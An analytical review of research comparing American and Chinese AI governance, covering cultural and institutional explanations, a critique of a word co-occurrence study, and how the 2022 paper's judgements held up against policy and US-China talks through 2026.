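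Chen and Xu also argue that companies and the public influence these rules. In February 2024 a video blogger with millions of followers pretended to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in a Paris restaurant. The police gave her an administrative penalty for spreading rumours, but the major platforms went further and banned her permanently. Chen and Xu attribute the ban partly to commercial interest, because advertisers avoid people the public considers dishonest. Culture is therefore part of the explanation, but the attitudes involved are those of present-day China and need not have ancient origins.

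Institutions can explain the American reversals too. A new president can repeal executive orders and appoint new heads of agencies. According to Lawfare, courts, companies, researchers and local communities also influence American AI policy and often disagree, whereas in China experts and citizens can comment only within limits that the state sets. American policy is therefore likely to change direction more often than Chinese policy.

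This account fits the evidence better than the philosophical one and needs fewer assumptions. But it doesn't explain why the two governments regulated the internet so differently to begin with. One-party rule is clearly part of the reason, and culture may be too.

### The best case for culture

Fung and Etienne make a stronger case for culture than Hine and Floridi do, although they compare China with the EU, not the US. They compared China's 2019 Governance Principles with the EU expert group's guidelines and found that similar headings cover different ideas. On fairness, the European text protects groups defined by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese one deals with upgrading industries, narrowing regional gaps and preventing data monopolies. European privacy rules restrict the state as well as companies, but the Chinese principle restricts only companies and malicious outsiders.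 Fung and Etienne attribute these differences to a Confucian trust in virtuous rulers in China, and to the Enlightenment and the experience of totalitarianism in Europe.

Survey evidence gives this some support. Fung and Etienne cite the political scientist Doh Chull Shin, who found that most people in East Asian countries with a Confucian tradition favour "paternalistic meritocracy" and put economic well-being above freedom. This is useful because it covers people the Communist Party does not govern.

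But some of their other evidence fits the Confucian explanation less well. Trust in government is lower in Japan than in many EU countries. In a 2020 Pew survey, 69% of South Koreans and 66% of Taiwanese thought AI was good for society, but so did 67% of Indians, who have no Confucian tradition. Economic growth might explain the optimism equally well.

Fung and Etienne also saw a cultural difference in tone. The European guidelines require AI to be fair, while the Chinese principles of 2019 ask developers to remove prejudice "as much as possible". China has since issued many binding rules, including a ban on using algorithms to charge customers different prices, so the soft wording may only reflect an early stage of its policy.

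Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, gives culture a smaller role that is easier to defend. He describes China's political system as officially Marxist but increasingly reliant on Confucian tradition for its legitimacy. He also draws specific conclusions about technology from Confucian ethics. For example, designers might make care robots ugly so that old people do not become attached to them, and schools should use AI teachers only where they cannot provide human ones. These are Bell's recommendations, not Chinese policy, but they show that the tradition can offer a government more than a justification for order. Confucian ideas plausibly affect how Chinese officials justify their policies, and sometimes which policies they consider, but there is much less reason to think they explain the overall difference from the United States.

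### The argument for cooperation

Hine and Floridi argue from the two countries' philosophical traditions that cooperation is still possible. Both traditions, they say, aim to benefit "the people", and conflict at home or abroad defeats that aim. To avoid conflict, a government must include everyone in "the people" at home and share the benefits of AI abroad, since other countries will resist one that hoards them. They conclude that cooperation is "the only coherent option" even for a government that cares mainly about its own society. In their view, each government should therefore accept more than one way to govern as legitimate, and negotiate limits both can share.

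Hine and Floridi also look for support within each tradition. They suggest that Americans could share AI as they once shared the telephone, and that AI might produce so much wealth that "everyone can be part of the AI-elect". This is an odd use of Calvinism, which holds that only some people are elect and treats their work as evidence of salvation. The Confucian sources suit the purpose better. Mencius taught that the people matter most and the ruler least, and that people should replace a lord who endangers society. A saying in the *Analects* praises those who seek harmony without being identical. They infer that a Confucian government should tolerate dissent, although a ruling party has an obvious reason to ignore a text that justifies replacing it.

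The argument's main weakness is that it moves from the aims of philosophies to the interests of governments. Hine and Floridi admit that a desire for power and dominance explains much of what stands in the way of cooperation. But even two governments that sincerely wanted to benefit their people could fail to cooperate. Suppose both would do well if they shared AI, but each would do better by keeping its own advances while the other shared, and would do worst if it alone shared. Each then has a reason to withhold its advances, whatever the other does. Each government would also need a way to check that the other was keeping its promises, which Hine and Floridi do not discuss.

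### Pluralism and human rights

Under Hine and Floridi's value pluralism, as under the ethical pluralism of the earlier EU–US comparison, only some values bind everyone. They can therefore condemn the detention of Uighurs while accepting that China may give the state a larger role. They also warn that there will be no dialogue if the US declares some uses of AI, such as social scoring, "never acceptable" and refuses to engage. This warning is compatible with their condemnation, since a government can condemn a practice and still negotiate about it, as the US did with the Soviet Union.

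Hine and Floridi never specify which values are binding. They allow that mass data collection may serve public safety, but rule out mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. The same cameras and databases can be used for both, so a negotiator would need a more exact limit. The Chinese government could also say that it already respects human rights and interprets them in its own way.

Hine (2024), in *Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen*, proposes a "values-pluralistic human rights framework" that she argues can accommodate both systems. She expects agreement to be harder because of tension between the two countries and because of America's coalition around AI with "democratic values". China has itself called for international governance that allows for different values.

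Human rights are a sensible choice because both governments already accept them in some form, but the treaties show how far apart the two are. The US has ratified the main covenant on civil and political rights but only signed the one on economic, social and cultural rights, while China has ratified the second and only signed the first. The two could easily agree on a framework that let each keep its preferred half, but it would not protect the Uighurs. Protecting them would require China to change its conduct, and its support for pluralism may well be a way of avoiding that. Hine's proposal adds the minimum standard that the 2022 argument lacked, but it cannot make that standard acceptable to a government that violates it.

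### Evidence of common ground

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for positions the two countries share. They read 44 government and company documents in their original languages and labelled passages by the risk or form of governance discussed. They then graded the overlap between the countries as strong (consistent agreement), moderate (partial agreement) or weak (fundamental differences).

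They found at least moderate overlap in every major risk category except privacy, where it was weak. Overlap was strong on user transparency, meaning how much users can learn about an AI system and its outputs, and they also found common ground on reliability. The weak overlap on privacy is consistent with Fung and Etienne's argument that Chinese privacy principles do not limit the state's own access to data.

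The grades depend on judgement. Two of the researchers graded each case and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not formally measure how often they agreed. The study is also somewhat dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump repealed in January 2025. They expect American policy on technical standards and export controls to change less than its language about safety.

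Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the US, the EU and China use the same words while governing different things. In their view, American officials use "AI safety" to mean how reliably a system performs, while Chinese officials use it to mean the system's effect on social stability. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability". Officials can understand each other's texts, but the same word leads to different procedures in each country, so agreeing on values would not be enough.

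Their evidence comes from policy texts of 2023 to 2025. A program moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which words appeared together. They then scored each pair:

score = log[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows containing word x, and p(x,y) the share containing both words. A score of 0 means that the words meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together. The results include these neighbours of "safety" and of *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security:

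| Texts | Word | Windows with the word | Of these, also with "safety" or *anquan* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Robustness | 15 | 14 | 0.38 |
| US | Reliability | 15 | 12 | 0.34 |
| US | Harm | 657 | 147 | 0.18 |
| China | Stability | 135 | 128 | 0.24 |
| China | Rights/interests | 75 | 75 | 0.23 |
| China | Society | 562 | 357 | 0.19 |

The American texts connect safety with harm far more often than with engineering performance, although Guo and Zhang conclude from the top American scores that the US treats safety as an engineering property. If the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word falls in 15 windows, so "robustness" and "reliability" apparently occur once each in the processed American texts. "Harm" must occur at least 44 times, and it appears in more than half of the 280 windows that contain "safety".

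The Chinese result is firmer, but Guo and Zhang overstate it when they call "stability" and *anquan* "operationally synonymous". "Stability" hardly ever appears without *anquan* nearby, which fits what Hine and Floridi found in earlier documents, but it occurs in fewer than 6% of the 2,294 windows that contain *anquan*. Part of the contrast with the US must come from translation, since *anquan* means both "security" and "safety" and Guo and Zhang compared it with only one of them.

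A better-supported finding is that terms for generated content and its labelling are the most influential in the Chinese network, as the explanation from earlier internet regulation would predict. This finding also suggests where Guo and Zhang may be right about the obstacles to agreement. An American regulator would learn little about a model's reliability from a Chinese filing on content control, so the two governments would struggle to recognise each other's safety approvals.

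Narrower agreements require much less common ground. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the US and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. The two countries did not need to share an idea of security to do this, because neither wanted an accident.

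## How the paper has been used and how its judgements have held up

Other researchers cite the 2022 paper mainly for its general conclusions. As of April 2026, Crossref, a registry that records references between publications, listed 80 works citing it. Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of the paper or repeated its word counts.

*Quantitative evaluation of China's artificial intelligence policies*, by Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), scores Chinese AI policies on indicators such as type, content, timeliness and tools, and compares them with European and American ones. Its literature review cites Hine and Floridi twice, both times for the claim that American and Chinese AI policies differ because the countries' philosophies and political contexts do. Liu and colleagues adopt the philosophical explanation even though the evidence for it is thin, and they don't mention the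 copied passages in local plans, for which there is good evidence. They also leave out the word counts, although they analyse frequent words themselves and complain that most research on AI policy lacks numbers.

Siddiqui and colleagues cite the paper and one that Hine published in 2023 as having "established" shared aspirations, such as an equitable distribution of AI's benefits. In the 2022 paper, at least, equitable distribution is closer to a recommendation than a finding. Hine and Floridi found that each government said it wanted to benefit its own society, and argued that each ought to share the benefits with others.

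### American aims after Biden

Hine and Floridi judged that American aims were "stabilising under Biden", who had been president for less than a year when they submitted the paper. For the next three years they seemed to be right. Biden's White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and his 2023 executive order called for ways to test AI systems before their release. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Trump's government began controlling chip exports in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded those controls on four occasions.

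Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. It opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

Hine and Floridi argue in *Winning the AI Race?* (2025) that the Action Plan mostly continues the strategy of several earlier administrations. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more AI infrastructure in America, and leadership in international AI diplomacy. They see the culture war as the new element, since the administration demanded "ideologically neutral" AI and removed diversity, equity and inclusion from federal AI frameworks. Hine makes a similar case in *AI's Great Power Paradox*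 (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2025), arguing that even Biden's policy rested on countering China, despite what it added about rights.

Hine also reports that the Action Plan contains only three substantive references to China, although the whole plan is based on a race in which China is the main competitor. The plan would therefore hardly look competitive under the 2022 paper's method, which treated the number of references to the rival in a document as a sign of competition.

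The meaning of "American values" has also changed again since Biden's AI.gov listed what the phrase covered. The Action Plan pairs American values with free speech and, under that heading, recommends that the government's standards institute delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI risk guidance. It also recommends that agencies buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". An order Trump signed the same day made this kind of neutrality a condition of federal contracts.

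The phrase "American values" has more practical force than it had in 2019, because a company can now lose a contract over it. But its meaning has changed. Obama's documents asked for more diversity in AI development, while Trump's second administration treats attention to diversity as a bias to remove.

Hine and Floridi were right in 2022 about the US aim of leading the world in AI, which was already stable before Biden took office, but they were wrong about ethics and diversity. Their 2025 paper is more accurate because it separates the aim of leading from ethics and diversity. Continuity in that aim is easy to find, since almost any American government would want to lead, and a company that has to comply with federal policy will care more about what has changed.

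### Light regulation

Hine and Floridi described American policy as light regulation that served American leadership. This was still broadly true in early 2026, when the United States relied mostly on existing laws and policies.

The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release to the public. Some officials began to say that some regulation might be prudent. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models for up to 30 days before their release.

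The government also acted more forcefully on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

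Jernite, Chen and colleagues, in *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey that runs to May 2026, help explain how a government with few AI rules can have so much power over AI companies. A handful of firms control access to the leading American models, so officials can affect the whole industry by putting pressure on one or two of them through purchasing rules, contract disputes or national security designations. Jernite and colleagues estimate that 15 companies with major stakes in AI, including two that were still private, account for about 38% of the value of American shares. In China, a group of similar size accounts for about 23%.

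"Light regulation" still fairly describes the rules that apply to most American AI, but not how the government now treats the most capable models. The paper's 2022 contrast between American markets and Chinese state guidance does not easily account for a government that writes few rules and intervenes case by case. Developers may find such intervention harder to plan around than China's detailed requirements. Hine and Floridi did discuss export controls, but as a measure against Chinese companies.

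### China's ambitions

Hine and Floridi suggested that China's goals might be over-ambitious, and that AI was becoming one technology among many in Chinese planning. The second suggestion has proved wrong. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The guidelines set targets of more than 70% "penetration" for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, although it is hard to say how anyone would measure that.

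The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. According to Jernite and colleagues, its AI strategy is both to build up China's own supply of the infrastructure and resources that AI needs and to spread AI through the economy. Chinese officials now expect other sectors to adopt AI, rather than listing it as one promising technology among others.

It is harder to say whether the goals were over-ambitious. The New Generation Plan aimed for China to lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and China has probably met that goal in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The count leaves out American companies that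 keep their largest models private, so it measures openness as much as ability.

The most capable models are still American. Citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the editors of the ChinaFile discussion called the American lead "narrow" and added that Chinese firms were arguably ahead in industrial use and in adoption across developing countries. One contributor disagreed and thought the gap was widening, partly because Chinese laboratories depend on American ones for ideas and sometimes for models to distil (training a new model on an existing one's outputs). Jernite and colleagues are sceptical about distillation because, by the American companies' own figures, some Chinese developers had very little access to their models. In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by some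 months.

A gap of months is small for a country that had fewer resources and limited access to advanced chips, and China has four years left to meet the plan's 2030 deadline for becoming the main centre of AI innovation. Chips may be the bigger obstacle. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an interest in saying so, because his government restricts China's access to chips and wants the restrictions to look effective.

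Comparing the best models may also miss much of what China wants. Graham Webster, the editor of the DigiChina translation project, told Hendrix (2025), in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, that Chinese discussions of AI are more about manufacturing and power systems, and American ones more about large models and the prospect of superintelligence. If China's government cares most about productive use, it could achieve many of its aims even if Chinese models fall short of American ones in 2030. All this makes the doubts of 2022 look too strong, but whether China will meet its 2030 goal remains uncertain.

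### Central and local control in China

Hine and Floridi used the idea of fragmented authoritarianism, in which local governments compete, to explain how Chinese AI policy works. By 2025 Hine had partly changed her mind, writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article that the early days of fragmented authoritarianism "have given way to a more centralised approach", with separate national rules for particular uses of AI. China now has such rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition.

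Webster likewise told Hendrix that Chinese regulation of AI is mostly central. It rests on three national laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Jernite and colleagues call regulatory authority "fully centralized" because a local regulation is invalid if it contradicts national law. But this principle is not evidence of a recent shift, because China's Legislation Law dates from 2000, well before the local AI plans that Hine and Floridi studied.

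A new law on development planning is better evidence. Jernite and colleagues report that it requires all local governments to make arrangements that fit the national Five-Year Plan and gives the plan's main projects priority for central funds. Provinces that once gained by announcing the highest target now have a stronger reason to match Beijing's priorities.

Part of the change Hine describes, however, may come from comparing earlier local industrial policy with current national regulation. The 2022 paper applied fragmented authoritarianism mostly to industrial policy, meaning the funds, targets and projects with which provinces pursued national goals. National agencies were already drafting the rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021.

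Local governments still seem to be an important source of funding. They provide the financial support that Cheng studied, and Jernite and colleagues describe state-owned companies that answer to local as well as central authorities. Local bodies also decide questions that the central government has not settled. In a Hangzhou case described by a ChinaFile contributor, a company argued that AI could do much of a supervisor's work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused it. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar case, an arbitration commission in Beijing ruled that a company adopts AI by choice, so it cannot treat AI as an outside shock that justifies a dismissal.

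These rulings also fit the 2022 paper's claim that China tries to balance innovation with stability. The same contributor expects the balance to become harder, since the Communist Party wants companies to adopt AI quickly but also fears youth unemployment. Hine still thinks this balance is the main logic of Chinese policy, and the rules and plans since 2022 give her good reason to. There is also strong evidence of more central regulation, but no strong evidence that provinces have stopped competing.

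### Talks between the two governments

Hine and Floridi thought there was still room for dialogue, and the two governments did begin to talk. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations the following year. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva. A ChinaFile contributor writes that the talks made little progress and that foreign ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

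The prospects for international cooperation on AI governance looked poor in 2025. Three days after the American Action Plan came out, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that proposed cooperation through the UN. Webster told Hendrix that its language was "pretty fluffy" and committed China to nothing specific. He also said that China prefers the UN partly because it has a veto in the Security Council. Hine doubted that the Trump administration would agree to substantive talks on global AI governance.

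Mythos seems to have changed this as well. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said that the "two AI superpowers" would work out how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Critics expected China to use the talks to complain about export controls, and doubted that either side could check what the other was doing. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials still saw a benefit, because Washington could learn about China's advances and weaknesses from the talks.

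The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within those negotiations, because the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

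The two accounts of the September agreement differ on a small point of terminology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), the report by China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms the dialogue and the channel but calls the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

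Bessent's wording leaves the scope of this agreement open. In the interview that AsiaOne reported, he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone choosing a single target would be covered by the first phrase but might not be by the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

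The dialogue is also hard to assess. Before the summit, Bessent said that a session in Shenzhen would cover sharing testing methods and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear from reports of the summit whether that session took place or whether the channel is working. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

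Hine and Floridi were therefore right that dialogue was possible. Hine was too pessimistic in 2025 if her doubts extended to bilateral talks, but she has been right so far about global governance, since Trump still rejects international regulation of AI.

Hine and Floridi's reasons for expecting cooperation have held up less well. In 2022 they pointed to the concern for "the people" in both countries' traditions. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, used similar language in October 2026, when he called for the two countries to ensure that AI "benefits the people", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But the Americans apparently agreed to talks because they feared what a particular model could do, and the topics since then have been incidents, testing and weapons, which two governments can discuss without agreeing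 on what a good society is.

In 2025 Hine and Floridi gave a more practical reason, the two countries' dependence on each other's supplies. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earth minerals, and America's Nvidia had 92% of the market for AI graphics processors. That year Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China as part of a deal in which China eased its limits on rare earth exports. By November 2026 this dependence was weakening, at least for chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the more advanced H200 chips, which it could buy under licence, because Chinese companies were trying to build their own. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

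In 2022, Hine and Floridi recommended a dialogue to work out which values the United States and China share and what limits follow from those values. No agreement reported so far covers surveillance or the treatment of minorities, the areas where Hine and Floridi thought those limits mattered most.
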